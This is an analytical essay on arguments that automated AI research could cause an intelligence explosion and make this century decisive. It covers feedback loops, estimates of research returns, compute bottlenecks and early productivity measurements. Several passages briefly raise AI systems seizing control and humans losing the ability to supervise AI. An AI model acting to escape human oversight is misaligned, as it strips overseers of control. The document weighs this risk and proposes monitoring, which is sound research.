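MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version of Jones's equation to relate research effort to technological progress. They calculate that fitting a century of progress at today's pace into ten years takes a 600-fold rise in total research effort, or nearly a doubling every year. The conservative scenario would give more than 300 years of progress. This holds even though ideas get harder to find, because they would also get harder to find over an ordinary century, and if technology is now growing steadily, β cancels out of the comparison. The result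 is therefore more robust than the software feedback loop, which speeds up only if r is above 1. Wasted effort does lower the total. If λ is 0.39, the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, a rough calculation gives about 170 years of progress instead of 300.

The equation treats research as pure thinking, but much of it also involves laboratories, machinery and trials that take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that total progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for slow fields such as particle physics. With so much thinking available, researchers could also plan experiments far better and learn more from existing data. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

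That precaution is a guess. In an 80,000 Hours interview about the paper, MacAskill recalls an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that labour accounts for about 80% of research and capital for 20%. But those shares come from a period when labour and equipment grew together, so they can't show what happens when labour grows ten-million-fold and equipment barely grows. MacAskill also suspects that knowing all of mathematics might change the world less than the atomic bomb did. This weakens the appeal to averages, because the pivotal-century claim depends on which fields speed up as well as on their total progress.

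### Decisions that later generations could not undo

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what such a pace would do to decision-making by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. Technology would speed up tenfold, but people would still think and parliaments would still meet at their usual pace.

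MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions of such a period "grand challenges". Their long list includes AI systems seizing control, new weapons, and the legal rights of digital minds. The decisions that matter most to the pivotal-century claim are those that nobody could reverse later. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may desert him, and AI systems that reliably obeyed him would remove that check. He could also copy those systems exactly, so their loyalty wouldn't fade over the generations. Two states could have AI systems enforce a treaty for ever, even if both came to regret it. In space, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers might keep it indefinitely. They calculate that the Sun gives out more energy in a minute than the minimum needed to send ten billion one-kilogram probes towards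 other galaxies at 99% of the speed of light.

Karnofsky's 2021 account of lock-in relied mainly on digital people. Obedient automated armies and officials are closer to existing technology, so permanent lock-in looks somewhat less speculative in this version. But MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give a probability that any of these arrangements would last for thousands of years, or compare this century with later ones.

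They spend more effort on the objection that people can leave all these problems to superintelligent AI as long as that AI is safe. They reply that a small group could seize power with weaker AI before any superintelligence could help to stop it. Some opportunities also close early. Governments are likely to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last important one has stood for nearly 60 years. Rival powers also have the most reason to agree to share power while neither knows who will win, because the winner will have little reason to give anything away. Until then, a state may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

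### Software, chip design and chip production

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would speed up progress. This loop is one of three that MacAskill, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe in a separate Forethought paper. MacAskill also explains the three loops in the interview.

- The software loop needs no new chips, so developers can use each improvement immediately.
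- In the chip-design loop, AI systems design chips that do more computation per dollar. Each turn takes longer because manufacturers still have to make the new chips.
- In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots run factories that build more chips, more robots and more factories.

MacAskill thinks people pay too little attention to the chip-production loop, part of what he calls the industrial explosion. He considers it more likely than a software explosion. Two identical factories make twice as much as one. If the AI systems they produce make the next factories even slightly more efficient, each doubling takes less time than the last. In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, d is 1, so any r above zero is enough for growth to accelerate.

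The difficulty is the assumption that machines can do every job in the chain, including mining and repairs. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect robots to become much cheaper as production grows, as solar panels did. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

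An industrial explosion could also last longer than a software one. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which leaves plenty of room for growth. For an upper limit on speed, MacAskill cites the researcher Carl Shulman's point that fruit flies can double their total mass within a week in ideal conditions. This shows that physics allows self-copying machines to multiply very quickly, but it is poor evidence about factories, because flies eat food that other organisms have already made, while a factory needs materials that someone has to mine and refine.

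According to MacAskill, Davidson is "only 50/50" on whether the software loop would speed up. Even if it did, he thinks it might stop after about a thousandfold gain in efficiency, comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In theory, a gain of up to a billionfold may be possible. Forethought's case for drastic change therefore doesn't depend entirely on software.

### Whether the same people changed their argument

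Of four prominent defenders or popularisers of these ideas, only MacAskill clearly announced a change of mind. 80,000 Hours titled the part of its interview in which he did so "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He now says that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time", for reasons that all concern AI. Models do well on tests of machine-learning research, trends in computing and efficiency are steep and well documented, and spending on AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. He does not say in that discussion that this is the most influential century of all.

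MacAskill's use of economic history also changed. In 2019 he listed the long-run acceleration of growth as evidence for the claim he doubted. In the interview, he says people cite the steady progress of the last 100 years as a reason to expect nothing dramatic.

Davidson shifted his emphasis from the world economy to AI research. His 2021 report already depended on AI replacing workers, and his 2025 papers with Eth and Houlden use no figures from ancient economies. The argument now makes little use of the ten-thousand-year growth record, but it still relies on economists' growth equations. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and three co-authors published work in July 2026 on the conditions under which automating both software and hardware research would make research labour and output grow to infinity in finite time.

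Karnofsky's argument included automated research from the start. According to the summary of his series on Cold Takes, growth could reach the limits of what is possible within this century if it speeds up "in line with historical acceleration". A 2025 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, keeps the old title. Its description includes questions about whether the growth of the last century can continue, why researchers produce less as fields mature, and whether "a swarm of AI systems" could speed up research. These questions are weak evidence of Karnofsky's views because they are the podcast's, but they suggest that he still discusses growth alongside AI research, and they give no sign that he has withdrawn the earlier argument.

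80,000 Hours changed what it presented to its audience. It opened its summary of Karnofsky's series, *This could be the most important century*, with the speed-up of world growth since 1800, which it said "can't continue for long", and recommended Roodman's and Davidson's reports. In the MacAskill interview, host Robert Wiblin suggests that a software explosion may already be starting. He and MacAskill set GDP aside because it may not measure what they care about. An interview mostly conveys the guest's views, so this one doesn't prove that the organisation changed its own.

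### The warning from Chan and colleagues

By September 2026 the automated-research argument had support well beyond this circle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their involvement shows that people with influence over AI development take the idea seriously, but it adds no evidence about r.

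Chan and colleagues claim that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and mixed, but think the stakes justify urgent preparation. They don't mention the ten-thousand-year growth record. Their longest historical comparison is with the number of American researchers, which took seven decades to grow as much as an automated workforce might in months or years.

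They warn of three dangers. Threats could develop faster than the defences against them. A virus, for example, spreads by itself, but people have to make, deliver and inject a vaccine. As people do less of the research themselves, they could also lose the expertise and the opportunity to supervise AI systems. And a state or company that gained a large lead could escape the checks that normally restrain it. They also mention human extinction as an extreme possibility, and no further theory of lock-in is needed to explain why that would be permanent.

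The policy priorities follow from these dangers.

- Governments should find out how far companies have automated AI research. Companies would report on the pace of progress and on how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which economists need to estimate r. Governments could also place independent inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with power plants.
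- They should develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as safety conditions for continuing to develop AI, methods for verifying international agreements, and procedures for pausing work in particular data centres. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite.
- They should prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans, better medical defences and safeguards against the misuse of AI by governments themselves.

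Chan and colleagues make a weaker claim than Karnofsky did. They say an intelligence explosion "could be the most consequential technological development in human history", but not that it will probably settle the long-run future. They also accept that even AI systems better than humans at most things might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

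### The premises side by side

Written out as premises, the growth-history argument runs as follows.

1. Over thousands of years, world output has tended to grow faster as it got larger.
2. The cause was a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output.
3. Richer societies broke the loop by having fewer children, and AI that can replace workers would restore it.
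4. Such AI will arrive this century.
5. No bottleneck will stop the restored loop before the world has changed enormously.
6. The changes will fix the long-run future.

The automated-research argument, in the version that relies on software alone, has these premises.

1. AI systems will come to do nearly all AI research this century.
2. With the number of chips fixed, returns to research effort will be high enough (r above 1) for progress to keep speeding up.
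3. No shortage of experiments, data or time will stop the loop early.
4. Software has enough room for improvement to make the resulting systems far more capable.
5. Skill at AI research will carry over to broad ability in other fields.
6. Broadly able AI will quickly change the physical world, including industry and the balance of power.
7. The changes will fix the long-run future.

The newer list of premises drops the disputed claims about ancient output and population. It adds premises about AI research and about how advances there would reach the rest of the world. The older argument didn't need to show that AI's research ability would transfer to other fields, because it assumed that AI could replace workers across the economy. Both arguments end with the same premise about permanence, which neither economic history nor estimates of r can support.

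The table uses invented probabilities to show how they multiply along a chain of premises like this one. Each is the probability that a premise is true if all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Invented probability | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly full automation of AI research this century | 80% | 80% |
| r above 1 on fixed chips | 50% | 40% |
| No early bottleneck | 70% | 28% |
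| Enough room for improvement | 80% | 22% |
| Transfer to broad ability | 85% | 19% |
| Fast effects on the physical world | 80% | 15% |
| Lasting outcomes | 40% | 6% |

Six of the seven probabilities are at least 50%, yet their product is 6%. Even if every premise had a 90% chance, the whole chain would have only a 48% chance, slightly too low to call the conclusion probable. Multiplying can also give too low a total if someone forgets that each figure assumes the earlier premises are true and enters a lower stand-alone figure. The chain leaves out several other routes to the same conclusion.

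### This century or this decade

If the software loop fails because r is too low, AI can still make more money, which buys more chips to run more AI researchers and experiments. Suppose each doubling of software quality also leads, through profits and investment, to s doublings of the chip supply. Research effort then grows as A^(1+s) instead of A, and the condition for acceleration becomes r(1+s) > 1. If r is 0.73, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, s has to be above 0.37, and if r is 0.5, s has to be above 1.

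This easier condition comes with a delay, because companies have to design chips, build factories and generate electricity. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling through this slower loop takes five years and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Only two doublings would be complete after nine years, but the whole series would reach infinity after 25. On these numbers, the loop would be too slow to support a claim about this decade, but it would fit easily within this century.

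MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario doesn't need a feedback loop. When announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they stressed that they expect very rapid technological progress once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if compute stops scaling soon and algorithms improve more slowly. The premise that r is above 1 therefore matters mostly for whether change arrives within months or over a decade or more.

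The invented figures can show how much the slower route adds. Given full automation, the software loop has a 28% chance of meeting the premises about r, bottlenecks and room for improvement. If a loop through hardware and investment has a 60% chance of producing the same advance before 2100 when the software loop fails, the chance that one of them succeeds is 71%. With the rest of the table unchanged, the chance of a decisive century rises from 6% to about 15%. If full automation has only a 40% chance of arriving in time for a decisive decade, and the hardware route is too slow to help, the chance of a decisive decade is about 3%.

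Toby Ord's position also fits a claim about the century better than one about the decade. He told Wiblin that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than ten years away. He still finds an explosion credible, and thinks the possible speed-ups make self-improvement one of the biggest issues in AI even without one. He recommends preparing both for human-level AI next year and for its arrival after 2040.

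MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they hit power and other limits, probably within a decade. MacAskill takes this as a reason to expect change soon, because it makes the coming years unusually likely to produce human-level AI. If they don't, the most predictable source of progress will have weakened, and human-level AI will look less likely later in the century than today's trends suggest. MacAskill considers political resistance the strongest reason to expect a slowdown, and points out that governments have kept human cloning from happening without any world authority. He doubts that such restraint would hold indefinitely, because the gains from breaking it would keep growing.

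A slower explosion may also be less decisive. If AI progress jumps years ahead in a few months, whoever starts it could gain an overwhelming lead. Over 25 years, rivals would have time to copy, bargain or build their own factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by arguing that faster-than-exponential growth magnifies even a fixed head start. Suppose two countries follow the same hyperbola, with p at 1.5, and one is a year ahead. When the leader is ten years from the date when its output would become infinite, it produces 1.2 times as much as its rival. When it is one year away, it produces four times as much. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would never change. But the example assumes that the follower can't catch up by copying the leader's technology, and that assumption seems less likely to hold the longer the process takes.

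### The low prior without the growth record

To overcome MacAskill's low prior, defenders of the pivotal-century claim need evidence that singles out this century, as Roodman's growth curve would have done. The automated-research argument can provide such evidence without the curve, because it points to a one-time event that people can watch for.

Suppose that AI will take over research in one of the next hundred centuries and that nothing indicates which. Each century then starts with a 1% chance of being the one. If AI systems do take over research in this century, that uncertainty disappears, and the chance that this century is decisive becomes roughly the chance that automating research is decisive at all, however many centuries there are. On the invented figures, that chance is about 19%, counting both the software and hardware routes. This is far above 1 in 100,000 but still well short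 of "probably". It also applies only once automation is nearly complete, because partial automation might stall and is therefore weaker evidence.

The prior still has some force. Other decisive events could come later, and MacAskill's 2019 warning about faulty reasoning applies to beliefs about AI too. He now replies that people who reasoned from the details of a situation, instead of assuming that broad trends would continue, were right about the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI progress. He admits that this tally is informal and that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, tend to disagree with him. The tally is also weak evidence because it includes four successes he remembers and no list of failures.

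Growth history still helps answer those sceptics, because it shows that steady growth is recent and unusual, which measurements of AI can't do. Defenders can drop the claim that growth was hyperbolic and still make that point, since even Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution.

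## Disputes over whether the loop would run away, 2025–2026

The condition that r must be above 1 applies to AI systems that do all the research and never have to wait. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have disputed whether real systems would work this way. Their objections concern compute for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, the time each turn of the loop takes, and whether skill at AI research carries over to other work.

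### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If millions of automated researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here σ is roughly the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

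Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies for a software loop on a fixed stock of chips.

- If σ is above 1, extra researchers can replace experiments without limit, and the loop speeds up whenever r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research input counts, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates of r by three.
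- If σ is below 1, the fixed compute puts a cap on research effort, however many researchers there are. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved (β below zero). Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion by itself.

The cap depends on σ. If researchers and compute have equal weight, even an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort when σ is 0.5, but could raise it about 500-fold when σ is 0.9. With the higher value, the loop might run for a long time before the cap mattered.

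To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. For research compute, they had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year.

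Their first estimate of σ was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. The second estimate accounted for the growing size of leading models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, experiments get more expensive even as chips get cheaper. This estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

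Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, so in their data every company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They make less of the first estimate's sensitivity to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions 0.89 and 2.58 fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

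One reply to the objection is that automated researchers could learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. A one-off gain like this wouldn't change the conditions above, but researchers who kept getting better at predicting from small tests could keep increasing the number of useful experiments without new chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows whether the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs.

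### Software gains that depend on scale

There is some reason to doubt that small tests would show researchers what they need to know. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to account for a well-known estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the compute. The newer components and the change of basic design together made the small model 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total under 100.

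The rest of the gain seems to appear only in larger models. The biggest change of the period was the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at an easy level of accuracy and 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data also helps more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a gain of about 3,360-fold in total, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

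Anson Ho and colleagues, whose *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of the 22,000-fold figure, had considered this possibility and found the effect negligible. They fitted equations to published results for hundreds of models, which differ in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues made controlled comparisons, but their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), tiny by current standards. Their figures for 2023 extend a trend far beyond the models they trained, so their experiments are better evidence that scale has an effect than of how large that effect is.

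If Gundlach and colleagues are right, past estimates of software progress include some gains that came from buying chips. They illustrate this with a developer who trains the same kind of Transformer on more and more compute and discovers nothing new. The model's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Estimates of r divide software progress by the growth of research effort, so this would make them too high for a loop on fixed chips. If the threefold yearly gain usually assumed for language models would have been only twofold without growth in compute, an r of 1.39, the average that Chan and colleagues used, would fall to about 0.88. The twofold figure is invented, and the true correction could be smaller, since a company that stopped adding chips today would keep the scale it has already reached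 and lose only the gains from scaling further.

Automated researchers would also have trouble finding improvements that depend on scale, because a design that looks mediocre or even harmful in a small test might be the next Transformer. The study stops in 2023, however, and leaves out training methods that teach models to reason, which have mattered a good deal since. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some of those gains depend on scale too, so including them would not necessarily help the case for a software explosion.

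### Tasks that AI cannot do

Even with plenty of compute, a loop could slow down because people still have to do part of the work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models the whole economy as a network in which progress in one sector can speed up research in others. Growth can explode even if no sector improves itself fast enough to do so alone, because gains can pass through several sectors before returning to the one where they began.

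Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to AI and add up the strengths of three loops. In the first, better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find better algorithms. When AI does all the research on fixed chips, the strength of this loop is r. In the second, more capable AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more training compute and data. In the third, the same money buys compute for experiments and for running automated researchers. Progress speeds up if the three strengths add up to more than 1. With invented strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 1.1, so progress speeds up even though r is well below 1.

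In the model of Davidson and his co-authors, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. This result depends on the assumption that no task is a hard bottleneck. The simplest way to model this is to let every 1% increase in automated work add the same fraction of a percent to output, however lopsided the mix of tasks becomes. If AI did 13% of tasks and its labour on them rose a millionfold, output would then rise about sixfold. But if tasks were harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same millionfold increase would raise output by only about a third.

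The economists Charles Jones, whose research equation both sides use, and Christopher Tonetti defend the second picture in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the tasks that still need people "weak links". In their model, even when cheap machines do most tasks, output is limited by how slowly people improve at the rest. Automation still speeds up growth, but gradually.

If AI does a share a of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − a)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ now measures how easily one task can make up for another. The table gives this maximum for a few cases.

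| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 (no substitution) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 130,000 times |

Weak links therefore matter a great deal at 50% but much less at 99%. Davidson's side replies, and Chan and colleagues repeat, that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Bottlenecks would keep appearing, but AI would keep taking over the tasks that caused them.

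### How fast automation would have to advance

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, quantified "quickly enough". Like Chan and colleagues, he doubts the usual research equation's implication that a large number of weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

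With a fixed supply of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes very productive at the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks, but the same amount of computing is spread ever more thinly across them.

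Each condition compares a rate of improvement with the growth of research effort, as r does. For efficiency, Tadepalli relied mainly on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, he found that the compute needed has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. He pooled this with three other estimates to get about 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns on efficiency come out at 1.07, barely enough to meet the condition. The cost of running models is closer to what the software loop needs than the training costs behind most earlier estimates.

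Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli had to infer the growth of capability. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of the longest task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined this trend with the distribution of lengths among METR's tasks and concluded that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people. Counting only the 46% of the trend that he attributes to software, he put the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold.

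By this estimate, weak links are not the main obstacle. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the same inputs would give returns on capability of about 1.35. But the calculation assumes that only length makes a task difficult. Some research work may be hard for AI because nobody can check the result quickly, or because it takes judgement about which question to ask, and a longer time horizon on software tasks with clear answers may be weak evidence that AI can do it. If AI never learned to do some fixed share of the work, however small, the human share would stop shrinking and Jones and Tonetti's limit would apply.

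Tadepalli also drew each input at random from a range, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, some of them weak. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. Sources also disagree more about the growth rate of efficiency than about any other input. He took one estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, in which the part of past gains that doesn't depend on scale grew by only about 9% a year. Using that figure alone would cut the returns on efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.1.

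His model leaves out compute for experiments, and it never reaches full automation, so it can't describe what happens after that. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient. These simplifications bias the result in different directions. Still, under his model defenders need to show only that the human share of research tasks will keep shrinking fast enough while AI labour keeps getting cheaper, and no longer that AI will do every task.

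### The time each turn takes

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, feedback is continuous, so every improvement in A immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice an AI system has to help design its successor, and developers then have to build it. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that it determines whether growth could go to infinity at a finite date.

He begins with a point that holds even for continuous growth. The time A takes to rise from one level to another is the sum of the times taken by all the small gains in between, and each gain takes less time the faster A is rising. If dA/dt = A², the total time is finite even for an infinite climb. If dA/dt = A log A, the total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, though it still grows very fast. For example, if the logarithm of A doubles every year, A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year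 and reaches 10^16 after four.

An equation like this could arise if each automated researcher's productivity rose slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, since any duplicated work or shortage of easy ideas could bring growth back to exponential or slower. He says it would be little more than a footnote if it were his whole argument.

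Generation time makes the case much broader, since A stays finite in any loop whose turns have a minimum length. For A to become infinite by a finite date, the turns must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The size of the gains matters little. If the nth turn takes 1/n of a year, A is still finite at every date, even if each turn multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. But if the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, A becomes infinite by a finite date, even if each turn adds only 1/n to A.

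Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. In an invented example, each generation of AI doubles A and takes 20% less time than the one before, and the first takes six months. Without a minimum generation time, A becomes infinite after 30 months. If no generation can take less than a month, the pace stops rising after about 26 months and A doubles monthly from then on. At 30 months, A is about 8,000 times its starting value and still growing 4,096-fold a year.

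A minimum generation time is a good objection to the claim that growth would become infinite, but it does little to rule out drastic change. It also weakens the argument that accelerating growth would keep magnifying a leader's advantage. In the example, once both competitors are doubling monthly, the ratio between them stops growing. By then, though, the leader would be 4,096 times ahead of a rival following the same path a year later, which might be enough to decide the competition.

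### Long training runs

Training is the most obvious reason for a long generation time. Developers can quickly rewrite the program through which a model uses tools, but a better method for pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months to produce gains. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. Ord doubts that the fast loops could produce an explosion on their own, since each improves only a small part of the system. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own software tools will probably run out of useful changes.

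Better algorithms can shorten the slow loops too. If training becomes four times as efficient with each generation, a company can use one doubling to train a more capable model and the other to finish in half the time. Successive runs might then take four months, two months, one month and so on, adding up to eight months. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation, companies retrain each system from scratch, and the main conclusions still held. Retraining therefore seems to slow the loop, because part of each gain goes into saving time, but it doesn't necessarily stop it. The runs cannot keep halving for ever, and designing and testing a new system also take time.

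Ord expects the fastest plausible explosion to have several phases. Progress starts at its ordinary exponential pace, then accelerates as AI takes over the research and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it slows only as A nears some ceiling. That ceiling might be the limit of current chips or neural networks, or of what training data can teach, so an explosion could stop far short of the best possible mind.

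Researchers can't tell these paths apart from a measured speed-up alone. If an index of AI ability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the index would grow about 310-fold in a year but remain finite at every date. Many readers of the economic literature would nevertheless take the first three months as a sign of hyperbolic growth. Estimates of r have the same problem, because an estimate above 1 describes the range of A that researchers have observed, and returns might be quite different later. Ord counts such estimates as limited evidence for an explosion and recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report their generation times.

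He doesn't think his argument makes automated research safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers. That would be enough for MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the pivotal-century claim, which requires a century of progress in a decade, not infinite progress.

### Whether the gains would spread

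All these arguments treat AI progress as one quantity. Ord points out that a system with unlimited compute might still do poorly on tasks that can't be scored automatically, since much recent progress has come from training models on problems with checkable answers. Its measured efficiency could go to infinity while some of its abilities stayed below human level.

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities feed back into research, so the loop could run away while having little effect on everything else.

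Broad ability accelerates too only if enough of each gain in software efficiency, A, passes through to it. Suppose A rises at a pace proportional to A^1.2, so that the loop accelerates and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.2. If every 1% rise in A reduces the fraction that passes through by 0.3%, the growth rate of broad ability is proportional to A^(0.2−0.3), or A^−0.1, which falls as software improves. The numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly mild weakening would be enough to stop broad ability from accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues find such a weakening plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while other practical skills may require data that developers don't have.

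They call the clean separation a strong simplification. Software and proofs are also easy to check, so an acceleration in narrow abilities would probably reach large parts of mathematics and programming, and could later spread to harder work. Some narrow abilities may also matter as much as broad ones for the pivotal-century claim. An AI system that excelled at finding weaknesses in computer networks could shift the balance of power even if it were of little use in medicine.

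The loop could also cover too little of AI research to run away. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each uses half of the compute, making that one a thousand times more efficient cuts the total by just under half. Progress would surge and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt. A low limit on improvement would have the same effect. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

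They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new basic designs. If they are right, automated researchers would most easily find small, separate improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements of this sort added little to past progress, and that most of the measured gain came from one change of design. Automated researchers might still find the next such change, and a spurt could provide the labour to look for it. But a few good years of AI-assisted optimisation would be weak evidence that they had found it.

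Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a broader objection in *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D* (2025). They argue that deliberate research explains less of past economic growth than people tend to assume, and that investment and learning on the job explain much of the rest. They also doubt that companies could fully automate researchers without being able to automate many other jobs, because research requires a wide range of skills. They therefore expect AI's largest effects to come from its use throughout the economy.

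Their argument is stronger about economic value than about speed. Research contributed modestly to past growth while the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year, and that record can't show what would happen if the number rose a thousandfold within months. A software loop could also start inside a company whose output hardly registers in national statistics, so the size of the AI industry doesn't rule one out. The point about skills is harder to answer, because if the last research tasks need the same judgement and dexterity as ordinary jobs, AI would be spreading through the economy before the software loop had closed.

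In that case, the loops through revenue and investment would matter early. Cunningham and colleagues note that these loops can operate within a single company, which earns more as its models improve and spends the money on chips and data. They call this "self-evidently already occurring". These slower loops also bring the automated-research argument back towards Davidson's 2021 reasoning, in which AI replaces workers everywhere and growing output expands the labour force. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a decisive century remains possible, but an explosion confined to one company's data centres becomes much less likely.

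## Measurements of AI's part in AI research, 2025–2026

People inside AI companies can track the software and revenue loops by counting things such as code, computing and staff time. Since 2025, researchers and the companies have increasingly published these counts. The counts don't measure r directly, because people still direct the research, but they can show how much AI speeds up research and whether its help is growing quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Unlike population estimates for 5000 BC, which can't be improved much, these measurements can be repeated with each new model by anyone with access to an AI company.

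### Trials and surveys of developers

In early 2025, Joel Becker and three colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

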